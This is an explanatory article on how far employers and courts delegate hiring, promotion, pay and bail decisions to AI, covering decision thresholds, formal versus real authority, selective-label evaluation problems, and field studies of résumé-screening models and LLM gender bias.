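# Delegating decisions to AI in hiring, promotion, pay and courts, and the limits of that delegation

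## What is handed over when a decision is delegated to AI

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen and interview job applicants, to rate and pay staff, and to forecast how much labour or stock they will need. Courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, to sort evidence and to draft rulings. These are all forms of delegation, in which an AI system carries out some or all of the steps that lead to an outcome, while a person or an institution still answers for it. Employers and courts delegate to very different degrees, and a product's label, such as "decision support", is a poor guide to how much they have handed over.

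### The steps of a decision

A retailer has two hundred applications for one job as store manager. A judge must decide whether a man charged with burglary waits for his trial at home or in jail (the bail decision, in American courts). The law treats these decisions very differently, but they involve much the same steps.

| Step | Hiring a store manager | Deciding on bail |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Collect résumés, test answers, interview notes and references | Pull the charge, the criminal record and any missed court dates |
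| Predict | Estimate whether the applicant would leave within a year | Estimate whether the defendant would miss court if released |
| Weigh the possible errors | Compare the harm of turning away a manager who would have stayed with that of hiring one who soon quits | Compare the harm of jailing someone who would have come back with that of releasing someone who does not |
| Decide | Hire or reject | Release, set conditions or detain |
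| Give reasons | Tell the applicant why | State the grounds on the record |
| Hear a challenge | Look again if the applicant disputes the result | Hold a review or an appeal |

An AI system can take over any one of these steps without the rest. Transcription software records what applicants said in an interview but makes no predictions. A bail tool may produce a risk score, a number or category for how likely someone is to, for example, miss court. The judge still does the weighing, makes the decision and gives the reasons. The retailer can also choose its manager without AI and have a chatbot write the rejection letters, but the letters may then give reasons that played no part in the choice.

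Dividing decisions like this is older than AI. The idea that one unit can collect information while another has the authority to decide dates back to the organisation theory of the 1940s, according to *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026). In engineering, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made a similar division for machines. It set out a way to choose which functions to automate and how far, and separated acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The list leaves out giving reasons for a decision and letting people challenge it, which control rooms seldom have to do but employers and courts often do.

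Handing over the early steps of a decision can do more harm than it appears to. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, counts interpreting and prioritising information as a form of delegated authority. If the retailer's software ranks the two hundred applications and the recruiter reads only the top twenty, the other 180 people have lost the job during what the retailer may think of as sorting.

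### Advice, default and final decision

Delegation also has degrees. With advice, the AI recommends and a person decides, as when a recruiter sees a score beside each application and chooses whom to call. With a default, the output stands unless a person changes it, as when the system moves low scorers to a rejection folder from which the recruiter can retrieve them. If nobody acts, an application stays pending under advice but is rejected under a default. With a final decision, the output takes effect with no person involved, as when the system sends rejection emails overnight.

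An organisation can decide how much to delegate for each action separately. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which is about research teams, distinguishes permission to propose, recommend, execute, approve, stop or escalate. It suggests delegating routine, reversible actions broadly and requiring stronger authorisation for costly or irreversible ones. A retailer following this approach might let software schedule interviews unattended but require a person to sign every dismissal.

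A reviewer's signature may mean little, however. If the reviewer approves every recommendation without checking it, each applicant gets the same result that a fully automatic system would have produced, so the recommendation is in effect the final decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* gives a usable test: approval is substantive only when the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override the AI (decide against its recommendation) or escalate. Without those powers, the review risks becoming a formality, and the reviewer may be blamed for outcomes they could not control. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes an empty review more likely. A high rate of agreement does not by itself show that the review is empty, since a careful reviewer with a good tool would also agree most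 of the time. Judging the review also requires knowing what the reviewer looked at and what happens when the recommendation is wrong.

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans and passes the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about her data and her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and said that its contractual partners made the actual decisions. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that division of roles. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", and the EU court held that calculating a score is already a decision when the score plays such a decisive part. Otherwise, the agency would not have to explain the logic to the applicant because it would not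 have made a decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally would not have that information.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, notes that the argument depends on a finding of fact about how the banks behave. So the degree of delegation depends partly on how a lender uses the score. The same score might be only advice to a lender who often departs from it.

### Formal and real authority

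In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but usually will not if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things as the boss.

Their model is simple enough to borrow. A boss learns what the available projects are worth with probability E, which costs her effort; her subordinate learns it with probability e. When she is informed, she picks her own favourite. When she is not, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blind could turn out worse. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

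E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where B is her profit from the project she likes best and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the subordinate's favourite serves her too. The subordinate controls the outcome with probability (1 − E) × e.

In hiring, the recruiter is the boss and the software is the subordinate. If the recruiter has time to study one application in ten (E = 0.1) and the software always produces a recommendation (e = 1), then in 90 percent of cases real authority lies with whoever configured the software, although the recruiter signs every decision. The employer gets 82 percent of the best attainable result if α is 0.8, and 37 percent if α is 0.3. Software has no ambitions of its own, so α here depends on how close its target is to what the employer wants. A model built to find people who will stay for a year may serve an employer poorly if the job needs good salespeople.

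In Aghion and Tirole's model, approving without checking can be sensible for a reviewer with no time, so telling reviewers to try harder will not do much if their caseload stays the same. They list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. Their two main reasons for giving away formal authority as well are that the subordinate then works harder at gathering information and is more willing to take the job. Neither reason has an obvious counterpart in software, so the case for letting a machine make the final decision has to rest on something else, such as accuracy, speed or cost.

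*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied the distinction to AI early on, treating real authority as the capacity to put one's choice into practice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes how a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep formal sign-off, even if they don't rubber-stamp its proposals. A manager who carefully interviews five finalists still chooses only among those the software left in. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, observe that delegation and organisational rules can also give authority to a machine's output, even though the system has no human understanding of its role. If recruiters must write a page of justification to override the software but nothing to approve its recommendation, that rule gives the software more authority.

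### Prediction, judgment and the threshold

The table puts predicting and weighing errors on separate rows because they call for different things. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, describe prediction as information about the state of the world and judgment as working out the payoff of each action in each state. Their example is a card payment that may be fraudulent. A bank that knew the truth would have no trouble deciding. A bank that has only a probability must also know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad to pay a thief. Judgment, in this sense, is deciding how much each kind of outcome and error matters. (What a court issues is a ruling.)

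The two fit together in a short formula. In the bail case, a false positive is the detention of someone who would have come back, and a false negative is the release of someone who does not. Call their costs c_FP and c_FN, and let p be the probability that the defendant would miss court. Detention is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Release is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p × c_FN. Detention is the cheaper course when

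p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a version of this rule for any choice between two classes, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives the rule for bail and lending.

Suppose one court holds that a wrongful release is four times as bad as a wrongful detention. Then c_FP is 1, c_FN is 4, and the threshold for detention is 1/5, or 0.20. Another court holds the reverse, so its threshold is 4/5, or 0.80. Both courts receive the same prediction, which may be perfectly accurate, that a defendant has a 0.35 probability of missing court. The first court detains him because the expected loss is 0.65 from detention and 1.40 from release. The second releases him because the expected loss is 2.60 from detention and 0.35 from release.

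Disputes over such tools often confuse the risk estimate with the threshold for detention. Better data can improve the estimate of 0.35, but it can't determine whether the threshold should be 0.20 or 0.80, because that depends on how much weight the court gives to needless detention. A court that gave it no weight would set the threshold at zero and jail everyone with any risk at all.

Someone always chooses the threshold, even if only by keeping the default. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms aim for the highest overall accuracy and so implicitly use 0.5, which the formula gives only when the two errors are equally bad. An employer who keeps that threshold is treating them as equally bad, perhaps without realizing it. The right threshold can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, refusing a payment gains $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was honest, while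 approving it loses the full amount if it was fraudulent and earns 2 percent if it was honest. On those figures, a $1,000 payment is worth refusing once the chance of fraud passes about 4 percent, but a $20 payment only once it passes about 34 percent. Similarly, a bad hire does more harm in some jobs than in others.

The loss assigned to each error must be measured relative to the correct decision. Corbett-Davies and Goel value preventing a crime at twice the harm of a detention, which gives a threshold of 50 percent. Putting 1 and 2 directly into the formula would give 33 percent, but that ignores the harm detention does even when the prediction is right. A mistaken release fails to prevent a crime (2) but avoids a detention (1), so the net loss is 1.

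Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that the rule has limits. The harm from a wrong decision may differ between people, the decision-maker may dislike risk, one decision may change the value of others, and there may not be room to give everyone the better option. The last limit applies directly to hiring. The retailer has a single vacancy, so it must rank applicants, and one who clears any sensible threshold can still lose to somebody better. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) adds that a decision-maker may want to include other values, such as what people deserve or a priority for the worse off. Courts also have more than two options. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), on an American bail tool, therefore weighs the harm of a bad outcome against that of a decision harsher than necessary, across several levels of severity.

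American law leaves this weighing to judges. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) notes that there is no consensus on how probable a future crime must be to justify detention before trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* suggests that policymakers could work out the best rule from stated costs and adopt it as the recommendation to judges. That would make the weighing open and uniform, but it would also take it away from the judge, who would receive a recommendation such as "detain" instead of a probability to act on. People may give up the weighing willingly, since judgment takes effort. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), a theoretical paper, shows that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them.

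### Scoring models and large language models

Most systems that employers and courts use for these steps are either scoring models or large language models, and the two types need different kinds of scrutiny.

Developers build a scoring model from past cases whose outcomes they know, such as employees who stayed or left and defendants who did or did not appear in court. The premise, as the CJEU describes it for credit, is that one can predict a person's behaviour from that of a group with comparable characteristics. Many bail tools, according to Pollanen, simply add up points for prior convictions, arrests, missed court dates and pending charges. The result is often a band, for example from 1 to 10, which somebody has to translate into a probability before applying the threshold rule. The training data are also incomplete, a problem known as selective labels, because an employer sees how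 long people stay only if it hired them, and a court sees who returns only among those it released.

A large language model (LLM), the type of system behind ChatGPT, learns from vast amounts of text. It can read a résumé in any format, hold an interview, summarise a case file and draft a ruling. It can therefore do things that a scoring model cannot, such as ask questions, give reasons and answer a challenge. It can rank applicants without any record of how earlier hires turned out, which is convenient but means that the ranking may rest on no outcome data. An LLM will estimate how likely an applicant is to leave if asked, but nothing guarantees that the estimate matches how often such applicants leave. It can also hallucinate, or present false content as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. The reasons it writes may be fluent even when they do not describe what produced the result.

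A vendor can combine an LLM that rates each interview with a scoring model that uses the ratings to estimate the probability that the candidate will stay in the job. If the LLM misreads an answer, the recruiter sees only a slightly lower probability and can't tell which sentence caused it.

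## Testing whether the AI decides better than the people it would replace

A retailer considering such a system needs to know whether it would choose store managers better than its recruiters do now. To test this, the retailer names the outcome that matters, chooses a way to measure it, compares the results of people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI, and then counts the costs. Naming the outcome comes first because a tool can pass every later step while predicting the wrong thing.

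### Naming the outcome

The retailer wants managers who run their stores well, but its records show whom it hired and how supervisors rated them. A model trained on past hires learns to predict which applicants recruiters liked, and one trained on ratings learns to predict how supervisors will rate people. Both predict other people's judgments instead of the quality of the work, which is the target problem. If supervisors underrate people who leave on time to collect their children, the model will too, and it will still look accurate if the retailer checks it against the same ratings. *Artificial or intelligent?*, an article on selecting medical students and doctors, describes a similar problem. Researchers have often fallen back on supervisors' ratings because there is no consensus on what makes a good doctor.

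Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested résumé-screening models on applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 firm. They estimated that the firm would hire 32 percent of the applicants a conventional model chose for interview, compared with 10 percent of those its recruiters chose, which would save many interviews. But the firm's interviewers decided who counted as a success, so the result shows that the model predicts their choices well. The researchers had job ratings and promotions for only a small subset of those hired. For that subset, the models' scores tracked later performance better than the scores of a model built to imitate the recruiters. Li and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

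A bias can reverse direction depending on what the model is trained to predict. Suppose a manager holds Black applicants to a higher bar. A model trained on the manager's decisions will probably copy the bias, as Miller (2020) explains in an article for Stanford's business school. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) analyses a model trained instead on how productive the hired people turned out to be. The manager hired only unusually strong Black applicants, so those in the data look better than Black applicants in general, and the model overrates the group.

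### Choosing a measure

The obvious measure, accuracy (the share of predictions that are correct), can mislead badly. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that if fewer than 5 percent of arrestees reoffend, a model that predicts nobody will is right more than 95 percent of the time. Such a model is useless because it identifies none of the people who will reoffend.

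Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose 10 of 50 managers left within a year. That gives 400 pairs of one leaver and one stayer. If the model rated the leaver as the higher risk in 280 of them, its AUC is 0.70. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

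A model that ranks people well can still be poorly calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match actual rates, so that about 10 percent of the people given a 10 percent risk go on to do the thing predicted. Halving all of a calibrated model's probabilities doesn't change the ranking, and so doesn't change the AUC, but a defendant whose real risk is 0.35 now gets a score of 0.175. A court that detains people above a threshold of 0.20 would release him, even though his real risk is above it. A model that gives every applicant the average risk is perfectly calibrated but can't rank them, so its AUC is 0.5. A retailer filling one vacancy mainly needs a good ranking, while a court applying a threshold needs calibrated probabilities. Very few validation studies of criminal risk tools report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

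Neither measure works for a recruiter who only says yes or no, because there are no probabilities to rank or check. The fair comparison is to have the model select as many people as the recruiter did and see which selections turned out better.

### Three arrangements, three answers

A good AUC shows that a tool predicts something, but recruiters may predict it just as well. Even a tool that predicts better than recruiters may not improve their decisions, because they can ignore it, or follow it when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi insist that, for courts, each of these comparisons needs its own evidence.

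The results differ between tasks. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data from a Wisconsin trial of a bail tool. They found that the tool's advice did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and that the tool alone would have tended to do worse than the judge. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier experiments on face matching, where people judge whether two photographs show the same person. In those experiments, people with AI help never surpassed the accuracy of the AI alone.

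### Outcomes that nobody observes

A firm that compares its recruiters with an AI deciding alone knows outcomes only for the people the recruiters hired, a problem called selective labels. Say a firm hires 200 of 1,000 applicants, and 140 of them (70 percent) stay for a year. A model would have picked 200 people, including 80 of those the firm hired, and 64 of those 80 (80 percent) stayed. These figures don't show that the model chooses better, because the recruiters also chose those 80 people and the firm doesn't know whether the model's other 120 picks would have stayed. The model's true rate could be anywhere from 32 percent, if none of the 120 would have stayed, to 92 percent, if all of them would have.

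Of the 120 people the firm hired and the model would have rejected, 76 stayed. The model's choices would have been better only if more than 76 of the 120 people it would have hired instead, about 63 percent, had stayed, and the firm has no outcomes for them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) reports the same gap in the evidence for small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when the AI was stricter than the loan officers, but there were no records when it was more lenient, because no loan had been made.

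The gap distorts training as well as testing. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a simple case in which a model accepts only one type of applicant and everyone it accepts succeeds. Retraining on those results pushes its predictions for that type as high as its settings allow and gives it no information about other applicants.

Random assignment is the cleanest remedy. The firm randomly chooses which applications reach recruiters with the AI's recommendation attached. Suppose each group has 1,000 applications and the recruiters hire 200 from each. Without the AI, 140 of the hires stay, and with it, 150 do. Because assignment was random, each group contained about the same number of people who would have stayed. Recruiters with the AI hired ten more of them and therefore rejected about ten fewer, although the firm can't identify which ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues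 use this logic to measure the change in both kinds of error, hiring people who leave and rejecting people who would have stayed. The firm can then weight each error by how much it matters. The method requires that the recommendation affect outcomes only through the hiring decision. This condition would fail if, for example, an applicant learned of a low score and became discouraged.

The same trial gives only a range for how well the AI would decide alone, since the AI never decided anything. The range is wider the more often the AI would accept people whom the recruiters rejected.

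A firm that cannot run a trial can use differences in how lenient its decision-makers are. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) calls its version of this method "contraction". For example, a firm might assign applications to recruiters at random, and a lenient recruiter might hire 40 of 100 while a strict one hires 20 of 100. The model then drops the 20 it rates lowest from the lenient recruiter's 40. The firm knows how the remaining 20 turned out, so it can compare them with the strict recruiter's 20. This tests the model only as a second filter and doesn't show how it would do with applicants whom even the lenient recruiter rejected.

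Another method estimates the missing outcomes of rejected people from the outcomes of similar people who were accepted. Li and colleagues obtained their 32 and 10 percent this way. The method works only if the decision-makers had no important information that is missing from the data. That was plausible in Li and colleagues' study because the screeners saw little more than the résumé and never met the applicants. Where decision-makers see more than the records show, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a range of possible results instead of a single figure.

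The firm can also hire some of the people it would normally reject. Suppose it hired 30 at random from the model's 120 picks whose outcomes are unknown, and 24 stayed. That would be 80 percent, give or take about 14 points, and the low end of that range, about 66 percent, is just above the 63 percent the model needs. Failed trial hires cost money, so it helps to choose the applicants the firm can learn the most from. Li and colleagues built a second model that raises applicants' scores when its estimate of them is uncertain. They estimated that the firm would hire 27 percent of that model's picks, a little below the rate for the conventional model's picks but still far above the rate for the recruiters' picks.

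### The record of formulas against experts

The case for using formulas to make predictions is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 Illinois parolees that scored each one by a simple tally of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences. Three prison psychiatrists who also made predictions were slightly better than the tally at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*). In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons and found almost none in which the experts predicted better than the formula.

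By 1996 Grove and Meehl had collected 136 studies comparing formulas with experts, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violations and bankruptcies. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. Results counted as level unless the gap was at least as large as 60 percent correct against 50. In most of the studies the experts had all the formula's information and more. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report of the comparison by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10 percent.

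Hiring shows a larger gap. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies of employees and students. Predictions of job performance had a correlation of 0.44 with the later result (1 would be a perfect match) when a formula combined the information, and 0.28 when experts combined it in their heads. For promotion, the figures were closer, at 0.42 and 0.36. The target problem applies here too, because the performance measures included supervisors' ratings.

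Inconsistency accounts for much of the experts' shortfall. The same expert can give a test score great weight for one candidate and little for the next. Kuncel and colleagues cite research in which a formula fitted to an expert's own past predictions predicted better than the expert did. Experts also differ from one another, so an applicant's chances depend partly on who reviews the application. A fixed formula removes both kinds of inconsistency, but it applies any mistake it contains to every applicant. An LLM may not be as consistent as a formula, since it can score the same résumé differently on two runs.

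Much of the gain doesn't require AI. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* found that formulas beat intuition even when every factor gets the same weight. A retailer testing an expensive model should also test a spreadsheet that adds up four or five sensible scores. If the spreadsheet does as well, the retailer can use it instead of buying the model.

These averages are a weaker guide to any single decision. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites a survey across several fields that found statistical methods had a small but consistent advantage over human judgment, of 0.12 standard deviations. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* notes that simple human rules of thumb have sometimes beaten statistical models, and that reviews mixing finance, medicine and education are hard to apply to one clinic.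 Such reviews are also hard to apply to one employer.

### Where a formula can lose

People sometimes know things that are not in the data. An applicant may mention in an interview that she is moving abroad in the spring. For courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of remorse and a gang tattoo, but add that a judge who can see those can also be swayed by demeanour or tiredness. A firm can check whether the extra information helps. In the study by Li and colleagues, applicants reached screeners at random, and those who got past strict screeners did no better than those who got past lenient ones. If the screeners had used valuable private knowledge, the strict ones' picks should have been better. When people do notice something valuable, Grove and Meehl would add it to the formula, which can include a skilled observer's rating as an input.

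A model may also become less accurate because conditions change after its training data end. Kuncel and colleagues give this objection little weight because the main dimensions of jobs have been stable for decades, and a simple weighted sum keeps most of its predictive power unless a factor that used to predict better performance starts to predict worse performance. Their answer is good for changes in the job but less convincing when the model itself causes the change. Applicants who learn what a résumé screener rewards can rewrite their résumés, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* treats such reactions as a normal consequence of deploying a model. The practical safeguard is to keep counting the model's correct and incorrect predictions after adoption, which Grove and Meehl thought a supervised clerk could do.

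When a decision has several goals, testing an AI on only one of them can mislead. The conventional model in the study by Li and colleagues raised the hiring rate but would have cut the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those interviewed from 9.4 to 4.2 percent. The model that gave credit for uncertainty would have raised that share to 24.3 percent. A firm that measured only the hiring rate would have preferred the conventional model and missed its effect on who was interviewed. Judges may care about deterrence and retribution as well as risk, so a ruling that departs from the risk score is not necessarily a mistake.

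### Counting costs, including effort

Formulas usually cost less than human judgment. Meehl estimated that reaching a decision through a case conference at the US Veterans Administration cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. But Grove and Meehl describe an exception, in which a commercial service charged about $30 to interpret a personality test that a clinician earning $30 an hour could usually read in 10 to 40 minutes. Errors also cost money, sometimes to people other than the decision-maker. D'Amour observes that a bad loan hurts the lender, while a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant and the lender never sees it.

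Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a drawback of delegating to AI that a test of accuracy alone would miss. Having authority does not make software work harder, but it may make the person working with the software do so, as it does for subordinates in Aghion and Tirole's model. Giving the authority to the software may therefore reduce that person's effort.

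In the hiring version of the model, the employer first gives the final say to either the recruiter or the AI. The recruiter then chooses how hard to search for a good candidate. Whichever of the two lacks the final say reports what it has found, and the other decides. The AI finds the employer's favourite candidate, worth 1, with probability E. The recruiter succeeds with probability e and prefers a different candidate, worth α to the employer. The employer can expect

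- with the recruiter in charge: e × α + (1 − e) × E
- with the AI in charge: E + (1 − E) × e × α

However, e differs between the two lines. When the AI is in charge, the recruiter has less reason to work, because the work counts only if the AI has failed. With a quadratic cost of effort, e is 1 − E × β when the recruiter is in charge and 1 − E when the AI is, where β is the value to the recruiter of the employer's favourite, relative to the recruiter's own.

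Suppose E is 0.7, α is 0.95 and β is 0.6. The recruiter then succeeds 58 percent of the time when in charge and 30 percent when not. The employer's expected payoff is 0.845 with the recruiter in charge and 0.786 with the AI in charge. The employer should therefore keep the recruiter in charge, even though the AI succeeds more often and its picks suit the employer better. This result depends on the recruiter and the employer wanting similar things. If α falls below about 0.83, the AI should decide.

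On the same figures, an employer with no AI would get 0.95, because an unaided recruiter would search hard enough to succeed every time. That exaggerates what effort can achieve, but it illustrates the paper's broader result that a more reliable AI can leave a firm worse off. A firm might also gain from an AI whose choices its staff dislike. In Miller's example, biased managers given an unbiased AI may read every application so that they can argue for their own candidate.

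All this is theory, and there is little evidence on how much effort people withdraw. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, reviewed 120 papers on designing workplaces around people and AI, and found only 14 with direct evidence on who holds the authority to decide. An employer can gather its own evidence in a trial. The trial should give the final say to whoever will have it afterwards, and run long enough for recruiters to get used to the AI and perhaps stop reading the files.

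## Screening job applications

Employers use hiring models mostly at the start of the process, when they have many applicants and little time. At the firm Li and colleagues studied, each opening drew about 200 applications, and recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants on the résumé alone. Li and colleagues also cite research in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on a résumé. In a 2021 survey they cite, 94 percent of American, British and German employers used automated tools to filter or rank candidates.

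### From job advertisement to rejection notice

The retailer first turns its advertisement for a store manager into criteria that software can apply. Zhao and Wei (2026) warn in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment systems, that this step can turn a preference into a hard requirement without anyone noticing. If "retail experience preferred" becomes "at least three years in retail", the software will reject an experienced restaurant manager whom the retailer would have wanted to interview.

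Next, the application form asks knock-out questions, such as whether the applicant has a work permit and can work weekends, and a wrong answer ends the application at once. This is the first point where the retailer can reject someone unseen. Knock-out questions suit real legal requirements, but they do harm when the wording is unclear or an applicant leaves the answer blank. Zhao and Wei would record missing information as unknown, not as a no.

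The software then parses the résumé. It usually strips out the layout, breaks the text into words and phrases, and sorts them into categories such as education, skills and work experience (Cowgill, 2020, *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*). If it misreads a scanned page or doesn't recognise an unusual job title, that experience is missing from the model's input. Cowgill mentions a newspaper's example of an applicant for a statistician's job who might lose out by writing "numeric modeler".

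A scoring model or an LLM then rates the remaining applications, and the retailer sets a cut-off, either a minimum score or a number of places. LLMs may be useful here only if they are asked to rank applicants. Fu and Shi's *You Are Rejected!* (2025) gave nine LLMs the role of human resources manager and found that none rejected any candidates when assessing completed personality questionnaires for engineering jobs.

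Everyone below the cut-off is rejected unseen unless a recruiter chooses to look. The losses from each step add up, and Zhao and Wei point out that even a perfect ranking cannot bring back a qualified candidate whom an earlier step removed. If the knock-out questions, the parser and the cut-off each wrongly drop 10 percent of the qualified applicants who reach them, the retailer loses 27 percent of them in all.

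A standard rejection notice doesn't tell applicants which step stopped them, so someone whose résumé was garbled by the parser doesn't know to send a corrected one. An employer can find these errors by recording where each application stopped and having a recruiter read a random sample of the applications rejected at each step. An employer may be relying on a model even if it has never bought one, since job platforms such as LinkedIn and ZipRecruiter use models to decide which applicants to recommend.

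### A field experiment with a résumé model

Cowgill tested a screening model at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained the model on several hundred thousand past applications and counted an application as a success if it had led to a job offer. The model used standard statistical methods that are older than LLMs. It started with over a million variables, mostly counts of words in the résumés, and discarded most of them.

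The model scored about 40,000 new applications and gave about 800 of them at least a 10 percent chance of an offer. A random half of the 800 went straight to interview. The other half went through the company's human screeners, who didn't know about the model. The interviewers didn't know how any candidate had reached them.

The screeners approved about 50 percent of their half, while about 80 percent of the automatic half were interviewed (the rest had withdrawn). With 400 people in each half, that is roughly 120 extra interviews with people the model selected but the screeners would have rejected. About 37 percent of those interviews, or roughly 44, led to an offer. These candidates were 14 percent more likely to get an offer than candidates whom both the model and the screeners selected, and 18 percent more likely to accept one. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more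 productive on measures such as lines of code added or deleted per day.

Cowgill argues that the model could improve on the past choices it was trained on because the screeners had been inconsistent. They usually turned down people without an elite degree, a referral or previous experience, but occasionally let one through, and the model could learn from how those interviews went. If the screeners had been biased and perfectly consistent, the data would have contained no such cases and the model would have copied the bias. In the experiment, the gains came mainly from the kinds of applicants that screeners had treated inconsistently.

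When Cowgill combined the model's score with human screeners' opinions to predict who would pass the interview, nearly all the weight went to the model. Screeners who knew what the model had chosen agreed with it on 85 percent of the applications still active, compared with 60 percent for screeners who judged independently. A formula with a few variables could recover 70 to 90 percent of the model's benefit, although Cowgill suspects that finding the right weights may require building the large model first.

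The experiment used the model only to grant interviews. Nobody lost an interview because of a low score, so the results can't show how many good engineers were among the other 39,200 applicants. This limit matters a good deal for delegation because most employers want a screening model in order to reject people. The company also made an offer to everyone who passed its interviews, which a retailer with one vacancy cannot do. The study covers one job in one location, and the March 2020 draft leaves some of its comparisons blank.

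### Why a model should sometimes try unfamiliar applicants

When a model replaces inconsistent screeners, it also removes the chance variation in their decisions that it learned from. Li and colleagues propose exploring deliberately, by selecting some applicants in order to learn from the results. They used 88,666 applications made between January 2016 and April 2019, training two models on the first two years and testing them on the rest. During testing, they updated both models after every 100 applicants.

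Suppose recruiters have interviewed only a few theatre graduates, who did slightly worse than average. A conventional model ranks the next theatre graduate just below the cut-off. It does the same with the one after that, and never finds out whether the first few were typical. The exploring model instead scores each applicant by

estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the estimate

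A business graduate with an estimate of 0.20 and an uncertainty of 0.02 scores about 0.24. A theatre graduate with an estimate of 0.15 and an uncertainty of 0.05 scores about 0.25 and gets the interview. As more theatre graduates are interviewed, the uncertainty shrinks, and so does the bonus it adds to their scores, so they keep getting interviews only if they do well.

The conventional model did much better than the recruiters, but it was not especially accurate, with an AUC of only 0.64. It did better because the recruiters' preferences barely predicted who would be hired. Among applicants who were interviewed, Li and colleagues compared the half the model ranked highest with the half recruiters were most likely to favour. Of the applicants who were only in the model's half, 17 percent were hired, compared with 7 percent of those who were only in the recruiters' half.

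Over the 16 months of the test, the exploring model's hiring rate was 27 percent and the conventional model's was 32 percent. That gap is roughly the short-term loss from exploring. The benefit should come later, but the evidence for this benefit is weaker. It comes from theory and from Li and colleagues' simulations, in which the exploring model was better at learning about changes in applicant quality. The main test also used old records, so the models could learn only from people whom recruiters had interviewed. A retailer that hires one manager has little chance to use what it learns, so exploring makes most sense for employers that fill the same kind of job many times a year.

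### Testing LLM screeners with paired résumés

Cowgill and Li et al. tested scoring models on applications written before ChatGPT existed, so the accuracy of LLM screeners has to be shown separately. Most published tests of LLM screeners check only whether they treat equally qualified applicants equally.

Since before AI, researchers have tested whether names affect screening by putting different names on otherwise identical copies of a real résumé and comparing the responses. Since only the name differs, a consistent gap must come from the name. The American four-fifths rule instead compares the share of each group that gets through, and a gap there can have other causes because groups of real applicants can differ in more than their names.

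*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven LLMs on copies of 120 résumés from 24 fields. One set of copies had 25 common male and 25 common female names. Another had neutral names such as Jordan, followed by "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them". The models answered three separate questions about each copy: how qualified the candidate was on a scale of 1 to 10, whether to hire them, and what salary to offer.

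Across all the models, women were 14.46 percent more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, but most of the models offered women less money. The overall pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar, and the largest was 11 cents, from Mistral for consulting jobs. An employer that tested only the hiring answers would have concluded that the tool favoured women and missed the lower pay.

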